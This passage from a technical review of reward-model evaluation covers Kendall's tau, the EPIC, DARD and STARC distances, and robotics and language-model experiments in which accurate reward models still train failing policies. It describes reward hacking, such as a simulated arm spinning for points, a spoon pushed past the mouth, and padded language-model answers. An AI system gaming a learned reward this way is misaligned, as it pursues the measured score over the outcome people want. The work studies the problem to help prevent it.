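Tau does predict the outcome if the learned reward equals the true reward plus random noise of a well-behaved kind. Let *X* be the true reward of a randomly chosen response and *Z* the noise, so the learned reward is *X* + *Z*. Assume that *X* and *Z* are independent and that both follow a normal distribution. The correlation between the true and learned rewards is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}}$$

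To find tau, take two responses and consider the gap between their true rewards and the gap between their learned rewards. The reward model orders the pair correctly when both gaps have the same sign. The gaps are also normal, with a mean of 0 and the same correlation ρ. After rescaling both to a standard deviation of 1, we can write the learned gap as

$$E = \rho D + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, W$$

where *D* is the true gap and *W* is an independent normal variable. Plot *D* on the horizontal axis and *W* on the vertical axis. The random point (*D*, *W*) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The true gap is positive to the right of the vertical axis. The learned gap is positive on one side of another line through the centre, which makes an angle φ with the vertical axis, where cos φ = ρ. The signs differ only in the two wedges between these lines. Together the wedges cover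 an angle of 2φ out of a full circle of 2π, so the discordant share of pairs is φ/π. Tau is 1 minus twice the discordant share:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\rho) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho)$$

Now suppose an optimiser finds a response whose learned reward is *c* points above average. Part of that lead reflects real quality, and part is lucky noise. For normal variables, the expected true lead is

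$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X, X+Z)}{\text{Var}(X+Z)}\, c = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}\, c = \rho^2 c$$

The real share of the apparent gain is therefore ρ². If the noise varies as much as the true reward, ρ is 0.71, so the real share is 0.5. Tau is then (2/π) × (π/4) = 0.5, and accuracy is 0.75.

Wen and colleagues use the same model but leave accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, because they consider the equation too complex to solve exactly. The geometric argument shows that the real share is exactly sin²(πτ/2).

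| Pairwise accuracy | Tau | Real share of the apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 35% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 90% |

Improvements in accuracy help most in the middle of the range. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% nearly doubles the real share, because it reduces both the noise and the number of misordered pairs.

The share of the learned gain that is real differs from the share of the attainable gain, which Wen and colleagues measure by comparing a policy with one trained on the true reward. Suppose best-of-10 sampling uses a reward model with true and noise variances of 1 each. The chosen response has an average learned lead of 2.18, of which 1.09 is real. A perfect reward model would choose a response with an average lead of 1.54. The real gain from the imperfect model is therefore half of the learned gain and 71% of the attainable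 gain. In general, these shares are ρ² and ρ respectively, so ρ² is useful for judging how inflated the scores are and ρ for choosing between reward models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calls this loss regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It is the mildest form of the problem because the expected true reward always rises with the learned reward, only more slowly, so optimisation cannot do harm. When experiments with language models show the true reward falling, at least one assumption behind this result must have failed.

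Assuming that noise is independent of quality rules out the error in the 100-outcome example. In that example, the largest error fell on the worst outcome, so high scores were a sign of low quality. Under independent noise, a response is equally likely to be overrated whatever its quality.

Huge errors are extremely rare when errors are normally distributed, but independence alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the learned reward is perfect except that one response in 1,000, regardless of quality, receives a bonus larger than any difference in true reward. About 0.1% of pairs are in the wrong order, so tau is 0.998. But best-of-1,000 sampling has a 63% chance of drawing at least one response with the bonus. It then selects a response with the bonus, which is usually little better than average.

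Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about training with a KL penalty. If the learned reward's errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme errors are sufficiently rare, loosening the penalty can bring the optimal policy to any level of true reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward while earning no more true reward than the starting policy. The researchers measured the errors of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, but they caution that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications, so future rewards may be less safe.

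The model also assumes that the relation between true and learned reward stays the same as the policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives answer length as a counterexample. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. A tau measured on ordinary answers would not reveal this error, because it is small until the policy produces answers unlike those in the data.

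The calculation covers how good the selected response is, but not how quickly training finds it. With policy-gradient training, speed also depends on how widely the reward model spreads its scores, a result covered with the experiments on language models.

### EPIC

Tau ignores the size of the rewards and how the environment responds to actions, so it cannot support a general bound on regret. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between rewards that does support such a bound. EPIC compares rewards on single transitions, each consisting of a state *s*, an action *a* and the next state *s*′.

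A plain correlation between the two rewards over a sample of transitions would penalise harmless potential-based shaping, so EPIC removes the shaping first. It replaces each reward *R* with a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, with *S* and *S*′ drawn independently of each other. The first term in the brackets is the average reward for leaving *s*′, the second is the average for leaving *s*, and the third is an overall average.

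To see how this works, add the shaping term γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward, and let *m* be the average of Φ. The three terms in the brackets then change by

$$\gamma(\gamma m - \Phi(s')) - (\gamma m - \Phi(s)) - \gamma(\gamma m - m) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\Phi(s')$$

This is exactly the opposite of the added shaping, so the standard form stays the same. The second stage computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of transitions and converts it into a distance:

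$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues use the correlation between whole-trajectory returns as a simpler baseline. When trajectories begin in different states, shaping can push this correlation to almost any value, for the same reason that it can reverse the trajectories' order under tau.

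EPIC can also detect differences that a training run would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid. Both rewards lead to the same best route if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. Training without slipping would make the rewards look equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

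The central theorem limits how much true reward a policy loses if it is optimal for the learned reward *R*_B instead of the true reward *R*_A:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\, \lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

Here regret is a difference in return, not yet a share of the possible range. ‖*R*_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and *K* measures how well the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies use. For every transition, *K* times its probability in the sample must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes it at any given step. If the sample omits a transition that one of these policies uses, no *K* is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. A large error in the reward model can therefore go undetected if it affects only transitions missing from the sample, as the experiments with simulated robots confirm.

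The theorem guarantees that regret shrinks to 0 as the distance does, in any environment with the same states and actions for which the sample is adequate. But the bound is very loose. Suppose rewards lie between -1 and 1 and have an overall size of 1, γ is 0.99, *K* is 10 and the distance is 0.1. The bound is then 1,600, although no two returns in this environment can differ by more than 200. The bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.0125, which requires a correlation above about 0.9997.

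### DARD

EPIC also needs rewards for transitions that cannot happen, because it draws *S* and *S*′ independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward's training data contain no such transitions, so its scores for them are likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC includes those scores in every comparison.

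Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw realistic next states. It computes

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where *S*′ is a state that could follow *s*, and *S*″ is a state that could follow *s*′. Shaping cancels as before, and the final step is again the Pearson distance. The third term still pairs states that need not follow one another, but they are usually close together, so the transition is at least nearly possible.

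Wulfe and colleagues built a reward for a simulated task of steering past moving balls. It matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. A policy trained on this reward did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. The distance between the two rewards was about 0.6 under EPIC and 0 under DARD.

Wulfe and colleagues prove that shaping does not affect DARD, but they give no bound on regret. DARD also depends on the environment staying much the same after testing. It works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward can then outweigh the real differences. This can happen when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is the distance to a goal.

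### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues developed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances meant to be small exactly when regret is low. Besides shaping, STARC removes a second kind of harmless difference. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 6 for the two states have the same average as rewards of 0 and 10, so they give every policy the same expected return. EPIC and DARD can treat these rewards as different, but STARC does not.

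The calculation has three steps. The evaluator first converts each reward to a standard form, for example

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

*V*^π(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* under some fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and *S*′ is the next state that the environment produces. The result measures how much better it is to take action *a* and then follow π than to follow π from the start. The evaluator then divides each standard form by its overall size to remove differences of scale, and measures the distance between the two.

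The car can either drive, with a 90% chance of success, or stay parked. Under the true reward, driving is worth 4 and parking is worth 0. A random choice between them is worth 2, so their standard values are 2 and -2. Under the learned reward, driving is worth -4.1 and parking is worth 0, so their standard values are -2.05 and 2.05. After rescaling, the two rewards point in exactly opposite directions, and the straight-line distance between them is 2, the maximum. If the car succeeded 99% of the time, driving would be the better choice under both rewards and the distance would be 0. Tau over the three outcomes is 1 in both cases. EPIC, computed on a fixed sample, would also give the same result in both cases because it ignores the probabilities of success and failure.

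Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC bounds regret from above and below. Take any two policies for which the learned reward rates the second at least as highly as the first. Switching from the first to the second costs at most

$$U \cdot \big(\max_{\pi} J(\pi) - \min_{\pi} J(\pi)\big) \cdot d$$

in true return, where *J* is the expected true return, *d* is the STARC distance and *U* is a constant. They call a distance with this property sound. It is also complete if some pair of policies always loses at least a fixed multiple of the same product. Soundness means that a small distance is enough for low regret, and completeness means that low regret requires a small distance. A distance that is both, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, must treat two rewards as equivalent exactly when they order all policies alike.

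EPIC has neither property, and Skalse and colleagues criticise its bound on two grounds. First, the original theorem covers only optimal policies, which training rarely reaches, though they extend it to other policies. Second, and more seriously, the bound grows with the size of the reward, when the loss should be judged against the range of returns that policies can achieve. Shaping can make individual rewards enormous without changing that range. If the best policy earns only 1 point more than the worst, a policy that loses that point is as bad as the worst one, yet the loss is small compared with step rewards of 100. They also prove that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even though they order policies identically in every environment.

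They criticize DARD because its standard form may not preserve the order of policies at all. They also construct a loop of three states in which two rewards agree on every possible transition but still have a positive DARD distance if the comparison includes impossible transitions.

The objection to EPIC is sound for a known environment, but EPIC is meant to cover environments that may change. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between reward functions can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If actions had no effect on what happens next and rewards depended only on the states reached, every policy would earn the same, and regret would be 0 however different the reward functions were. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment in advance.

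To test the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, then correlated each distance with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the standard form above. Details of the calculation can matter more than the choice between these measures. When the researchers kept EPIC's standard form but changed how they rescaled and compared the results, the correlation fell to 0.052.

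STARC's guarantee also weakens as the number of choices grows, because the constant *U* depends on the environment. In the 100-outcome example, the learned reward has a straight-line STARC distance of only 0.34 from the true reward, yet the optimiser picks the worst outcome. With 10,000 outcomes and the same kind of error, the distance falls to 0.03 and regret is still at its maximum. *U* must therefore be at least 3 in the first case and 29 in the second. A version of STARC that used the largest single difference would give the maximum distance of 2 in both cases, but only if the evaluator checked every outcome, which is impossible for all the responses a language model might write.

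Sampling is a problem for all these distances. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider a grid with 100 squares. It has at least 10,000 transitions if impossible jumps are counted, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD can give distorted results when the data lack rewards that their formulas use. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos propose another distance with extra averaging terms to reduce this distortion. They also object that STARC requires an estimate of *V*^π, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, the step these measures were meant to avoid.

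EPIC, DARD and STARC also need a numerical true reward for individual transitions, whereas tau can work from a person's comparisons.

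## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

In a simulator, researchers can compare a reward model's ranking accuracy with the true return of the policy trained on it. Such experiments have produced reward models that rank almost every test pair correctly but yield policies that fail.

### Accurate rewards and failed policies

Tien and colleagues gave an early systematic demonstration in 2022, using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm scratches a particular spot on a person's arm.

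To obtain trajectories of varying quality, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They generated 324 training trajectories, which form 52,326 pairs, and labelled each pair by true return. Another 60 trajectories formed 1,770 test pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the true reward, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

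| Task | Test accuracy | Policy trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | -42.7 | 10.0% |
| | | true reward | 3.4 | -5.6 | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | -27.4 | 60.3% |
| | | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | -47.2 | 1.3% |
| | | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97.0% |

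If no pairs tie, these accuracies correspond to tau values of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.86. Yet the scratching robot almost never succeeded, and the reaching arm succeeded in one of ten attempts.

The learned returns show that failed optimisation was not the cause of the poor performance. In Reacher, the bad policy had a learned return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the good one. The optimiser had found behaviour with a much higher learned return than accurate reaching, so there is no reason to expect that a better optimiser would have returned to accurate reaching.

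The same check gave a different result on HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs forwards. With 52,326 comparisons, the reward model ordered 99.7% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it earned a true return of 1,237, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. This time the better policy also scored higher under the learned reward, by 816 to 191, so the optimiser was the cause of the low return. Tien and colleagues attribute the reward model's success to the simplicity of the task. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input.

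### Why the arm spins

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, high joint speeds went with high rewards slightly more often than not, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight did little harm on the test pairs, where speeds varied only modestly.

Suppose a reward model mistakenly adds 0.1 points per step for each unit of speed. If speeds in the stored trajectories differ by at most 5 units, the error changes the reward difference between two trajectories by at most 0.5 points per step and rarely reverses their ranking. But a policy that spins at 100 units receives 10 extra points per step. The reward model in the experiment correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but its data contained no examples similar to a folded arm spinning at full speed.

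Feeding failed for a similar reason. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model could predict the labels from the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. It should have used the absolute distance, which rises again once the spoon passes the mouth. As a result, the policy learned to push the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

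Removing misleading inputs from the reward model helped in some cases. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. When Tien and colleagues withheld joint angles and speeds from the reward model, the trained policy improved dramatically. This did not help in Feeding, because the true reward also uses the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In Itch Scratching, the reward model's inputs were enough to determine whether a scratch had occurred, but the policy improved greatly only when the researchers added a direct indicator of scratching.

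Adding comparisons had mixed effects. In Feeding, increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 89.1% to 97.6% and the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3%. In Reacher, the same increase raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and the success rate from 4% to 10%, but true return fell from -13.3 to -42.7 as the arm began to spin.

### Noisy labels

Tien and colleagues also tried four imperfect simulated judges. One chose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Another gave less weight to the early part of each trajectory. A third skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and a fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

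Test accuracy stayed high under this noise, while the performance of the trained policies fell sharply. With the first and third judges, accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels, although the policies were far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

The first judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Collecting more of its comparisons seemed to make the policies worse, even though the share of wrong labels hardly changed. Random errors average out for behaviour the data cover, but more labels on the same kinds of trajectory do not correct the scores of behaviour missing from them. The third judge probably added to the problem by never comparing one failure with another.

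Noisy ratings harm some learning methods more than others. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* tested two methods that learn from ratings on the task of balancing a double pendulum, with a share of the ratings randomly moved up or down by one class. The paper's own method, R4, performed about as well with 80% of ratings altered as the older method, RbRL, did with 10%.

### The same reward on different states

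Tien and colleagues found that the choice of transitions can reverse how the distance measure EPIC ranks two learned rewards against the true one. A lower distance means closer agreement. In Feeding, they made the comparison first on the reward model's training data and then on the states and actions that occurred during policy training.

| Reward model | Distance on its training data | Distance during policy training |
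|---|---|---|
| Feeding, error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The reward learned from noisy labels looked better on the training data than the one learned from error-free labels, but it was worse during policy training. These differences are small and based on three runs. The change was much larger in the comparison between networks of different sizes, where the larger network's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.91 to 0.

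The reversal happens because training moves the policy towards states with a high learned reward, some of which the model overrates. Stored trajectories from an earlier policy contain few of these overrated states, so one model can fit the stored data more closely than another and still be less accurate on the states the new policy visits.

Some reward model errors are detectable in stored data. In Feeding, a reward model that could not observe the food had an EPIC distance of 0.684 even on its training data, compared with 0.165 for a model that could. The policy trained with the first model succeeded 4.0% of the time, bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food on the way, while the policy trained with the second succeeded 97.3% of the time. Comparing the reward models before training any policy would have predicted this failure, because the missing information also affected ordinary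 trajectories.

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they penalised the policy for moving away from the reward model's training data. This made performance worse, apparently because the policy exploited the penalty as well. Second, they repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and updated the reward model. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low and the policy was still poor. Fresh comparisons had helped Christiano and colleagues in Pong, but they evidently do not guarantee a good reward.

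### Kendall's tau across robot bodies

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, measured tau as well as accuracy. They wanted to learn a reward from videos of some robot bodies and use it to train a robot with a different body. In their simulated task, an agent pushes three blocks into a goal zone. Its body is a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper.

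The researchers left the medium stick out of the reward models' training data. They then tested each reward on 400 medium-stick trajectories of mixed quality and used it to train medium-stick policies, with five runs per method.

| How the reward was learned | Tau | Accuracy | Policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between videos of mixed quality | 0.80 | 85% | Good, but tries to push in as many blocks as it can at once |
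| Matching stages of successful videos | 0.78 | 84% | Best, consistently pushes in all three blocks |
| Matching stages of mixed videos | 0.61 | 75% | Worst, gets no block close to the zone |
| Recognising pictures of the finished task | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| Matching stages within groups of similar quality | 0.52 | 71% | Slightly worse than with comparisons |

The accuracy column counts all pairs, including those with equal true returns. The figures are consistent with tau-b if roughly 8% of pairs are such ties and count as errors.

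The last method in the table had a lower tau than the two above it but trained a much better policy. A sixth method had the lowest tau, 0.44, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how well the policies trained with that method performed.

Matching stages means learning to recognise when frames from two videos show the same point in the task. The closer the current frame is to the finished task, the higher the reward. This works when every video ends in success. When some end in failure, the method probably learns to match the end of a failed attempt with the end of a successful one. Mattson and colleagues found that the method's predicted reward rose sharply at the end of a failed trajectory.

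Policies trained on the true reward, which has a tau of 1 by definition, did worse than those trained on the reward learned from successful videos, which had a tau of 0.78. The true reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the goal zone. The learned reward gave the policy more guidance because it kept rising throughout a successful attempt, even while the agent moved away from the zone to fetch another block. Tau compares the returns of complete trajectories, so it does not measure how easily a policy can learn from the rewards along the way.

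### Agreement during training

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compares five methods that keep updating the reward model while the policy trains. PEBBLE, SURF and QPA learn from pairwise comparisons, while RbRL and R4 learn from ratings of single trajectories. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward. The table shows the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which is tau-b applied to returns, and the average true return at the end of training. The tasks are making a two-legged robot walk, a cheetah-like robot run and a humanoid stand up.

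| Method | Walker: TAC | Walker: return | Cheetah: TAC | Cheetah: return | Humanoid: TAC | Humanoid: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | -0.01 | 5 |

On the walker, the coefficient puts all five methods in the same order as the return. On the humanoid, the same two methods rank highest on both measures, and the other three learned almost nothing. On the cheetah, RbRL is last on both measures, but the order of the other four is exactly reversed. R4 has the lowest coefficient of the four and by far the highest return. Across the ten pairs of methods, Kendall's tau between coefficient and return is 1 for the walker, 0.6 for the humanoid and -0.2 for the cheetah.

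The way the experimenters measured the coefficient may explain part of the reversal. They used the trajectories that occurred during training, so each reward model was scored on a different set. If R4's policy improved quickly, many of its trajectories would have had similar, high returns, making them hard to rank. A slower method would have produced a wider spread of returns, making its trajectories easier to rank. Scoring all five reward models on one shared set of trajectories would show whether R4's reward was really less accurate.

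The methods also differ in ways other than the reward they learn. R4 collects more feedback early in training and chooses trajectories differently, although it did about as well without these changes in two of three tasks. A method that supplies a useful reward early could produce a good policy even if its ranking agreement over all of training is modest.

### Agreement on whole policies

Adikari and colleagues measured tau over trained policies, which is closer to the decision a developer makes when choosing a policy. They compared LEMUR with FPbRL and PbMORL. LEMUR learns a separate reward for each of two simulated teachers, while PbMORL pools the teachers' feedback in a single reward model. LEMUR and PbMORL each train six policies that make different compromises, and FPbRL trains one.

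The paper grades the resulting policies by hypervolume. With two objectives, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its true returns. Each point forms a rectangle with a fixed, poor reference point at the opposite corner, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover. A set of policies scores well if it earns high returns and offers a range of trade-offs between the objectives.

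| Task | Method | Tau over policies | Hypervolume (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | LEMUR | 0.94 | 48.6 |
| | PbMORL | 0.95 | 49.0 |
| | FPbRL | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| Hopping robot | LEMUR | 0.91 | 3.67 |
| | PbMORL | 0.35 | 2.27 |
| | FPbRL | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Closing a drawer | LEMUR | 0.36 | 2.40 |
| | PbMORL | 0.29 | 3.03 |
| | FPbRL | -0.17 | 2.90 |

Tau and hypervolume agree on the running robot, where two methods do well on both and one does badly on both. On the hopping robot, FPbRL has the highest tau but by far the lowest hypervolume. On the drawer task, hypervolume varies too much between runs to separate the methods. The success rate is more informative. LEMUR comes closest to policies trained on the true rewards, while FPbRL fails to complete the task.

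At least one of the figures reported for FPbRL's hypervolume on the hopping robot must be wrong. The paper gives a mean of 0.07 million and a standard deviation of 4.57 million, which is impossible for five values that cannot be negative. The learning curves still support a low hypervolume, since Adikari and colleagues report that FPbRL made no progress on this task.

Even so, the reward may not be the cause. FPbRL trains a single policy, so it cannot cover a range of compromises. It also uses PPO, a different training algorithm from LEMUR's. In a separate test on the running robot, PPO learned far more slowly than LEMUR's usual algorithm, even with the true rewards. Tien and colleagues' check could help show whether the problem lay in the reward or the optimiser.

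### Failed behaviour in the data

Large robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations because failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to record, and researchers often filter out the ones that occur. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this imbalance makes reward models too optimistic. They tested three recent models on videos of real robots that human evaluators had scored from 0 to 100, and counted how often each model ranked a pair of videos in the same order as the human scores.

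The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and reorienting objects, and to between 52% and 62% for tasks with tools. If the models' scores contain no ties, tau drops from about 0.5 on the easiest tasks to between 0.04 and 0.24 on the hardest.

In one video from the researchers' own laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still predicted high rewards because the robot kept making visible progress. A test set of only clean successes would not expose this error. When Tian and colleagues added videos of real failures to one model's prompt as examples, that model agreed better with people and made fewer serious errors of this kind.

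*The Right Kind of Wrong* examines which failures are worth collecting and extends the study to reinforcement learning on a real robot arm. The researchers adapted Robometer, the video-based reward model, with failures from four sources. An operator guided the arm by hand through deliberate mistakes, a robot policy made mistakes, a person acted out failures with bare hands, and a script generated failures in a simulation of the scene.

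They then improved an existing robot policy with each reward on three tasks and ran 20 trials per task. The average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions. Adapting with hand-guided failures gave the highest average, but those failures took the most effort to collect.

The cup-stacking task shows that an over-optimistic reward can make a policy worse. Reinforcement learning with the original Robometer reduced the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. On a test video of this task, the model predicted about 50% progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked.

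The researchers also computed tau between the reward models' scores and human partial-credit scores on 250 attempts. They conclude that such offline measures "only loosely predict RL success". On a failed pouring attempt with a human score of 0.4, for example, the original model's prediction climbed to 0.77, and the prediction from the version adapted with simulated failures stayed close to the original's. Yet training with the adapted version raised success at pouring from 35% to 60%.

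The study's design may partly explain the loose relation between agreement and success. For each source, the researchers used the 250 attempts to choose how much failure data to include, and ran reinforcement learning only with the best version. The resulting narrow range of agreement scores makes any relation with success harder to see. During training, they also combined the model's predictions with a human label of success or failure, which could correct some of the model's errors. Finally, the 250 attempts came from two other policies, so they may not include the mistakes that the trained policy later made.

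That last difficulty applies even to test sets with plenty of failures. Tien and colleagues' test set included many bad trajectories, but they all came from random actions. An arm that moves at random fails differently from one that has learned to spin. To detect the second kind of failure, an evaluator needs trajectories from policies trained on the reward model or a similar one.

### What these experiments can establish

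The Reacher arm is a clear counterexample to the claim that high accuracy guarantees a good policy. Because the experimenters knew the true reward, they could trace the failure to the learned reward and then to a particular input, which is possible in few other settings.

Very low agreement predicted policy failure more reliably than high agreement predicted success. RbRL had coefficients of 0.02 on the cheetah and -0.01 on the humanoid, FPbRL had a tau of -0.17 on the drawer task, and none of these reward models trained a successful policy. Between about 0.5 and 0.95, the same value could accompany either a good policy or a useless one. Three cases are too few to establish a threshold, but a developer could reasonably use tau to discard the worst reward models before training policies on them.

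The experiments do not show how often a reward with a given tau will fail. Most of them compare methods that differ in their data, their reward models and sometimes their training algorithms, so the effect of agreement is hard to isolate. A cleaner test would use identical settings to train policies on many reward models of the same kind that differ only in accuracy.

The tasks are also small, and so are the reward models. Tien and colleagues' standard model had two hidden layers with 128 and 64 units, and R4's had a single layer of at most 100. Larger models trained on more varied data might avoid some of these errors, although the larger network in the EPIC comparison did worse on the states that mattered.

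Most of the figures come from only a few runs. Tien and colleagues used three seeds, and the other simulated studies generally used five. On the real robot, a success rate of 60% over 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The best and worst adapted rewards had success rates of 73.3% and 60%, or 44 and 36 successes in 60 trials each, a gap that chance could easily produce.

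Experimenters also choose the test trajectories, and this choice can determine the accuracy. Suppose a reward model correctly orders 99% of easy pairs, such as an expert against a robot moving at random, and 60% of hard ones. If 90% of the test pairs are easy, its accuracy is about 95%. If half are easy, the same model's accuracy is about 80%. An accuracy above 95% on trajectories that range from expert to random is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can correctly rank two competent attempts.

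Finally, the simulator's reward may differ from what people would prefer. In a study of eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns. They used between 4 and 12 rating classes, and some classes contained a single trajectory. On Reacher, policies trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings, but the study still measured performance with the simulator's reward. If the participants cared about something that this reward leaves out, its effect on their ratings would have been treated as noise.

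## Experiments with language models

Experiments with language models use a stand-in for the true reward, usually a strong reward model. In these experiments, ranking accuracy predicts results fairly well for best-of-*n* sampling and less well for policy-gradient training. In some, the most accurate reward model did not produce the best policy.

### A reward model in place of the true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced the practice of using one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, both to label the comparisons and to grade the policies. Experimenters generally make the stand-in much larger than the reward models they test. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. A stand-in can grade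 millions of responses. Researchers can also train a policy on it directly, which lets them measure regret.

The stand-in also has flaws. If it overrates long answers and the reward models trained on its labels learn to do the same, the policies will write longer answers. The experiment will count this as an improvement, though a person might consider the answers padded. A stand-in and reward models built from the same family of language models are especially likely to share such flaws, so these experiments may understate reward hacking. The stand-in may also be least reliable on the unusual responses that heavy optimisation produces. For these reasons, some studies compare reward models with human votes instead.

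### Ten reward models and ninety pairs

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters, on about 105,000 comparisons, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the stand-in for the true reward, with the other nine as the imperfect reward models, which gave 90 ordered pairs. This design needs only ten trained models, but the stand-in is no larger than the models it is used to evaluate.

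For each pair, the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set that gives a better and a worse response to each prompt. They also optimised a policy for the same prompts in two ways, by best-of-*n* sampling with *n* = 1,280, which required scoring about 35 million responses, and by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, with no KL penalty. They graded each result by the normalised drop ratio, a ratio of gains in true reward that the paper substitutes for policy regret. A higher ratio means a better policy, despite the name.

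| Relation between accuracy and the ratio | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

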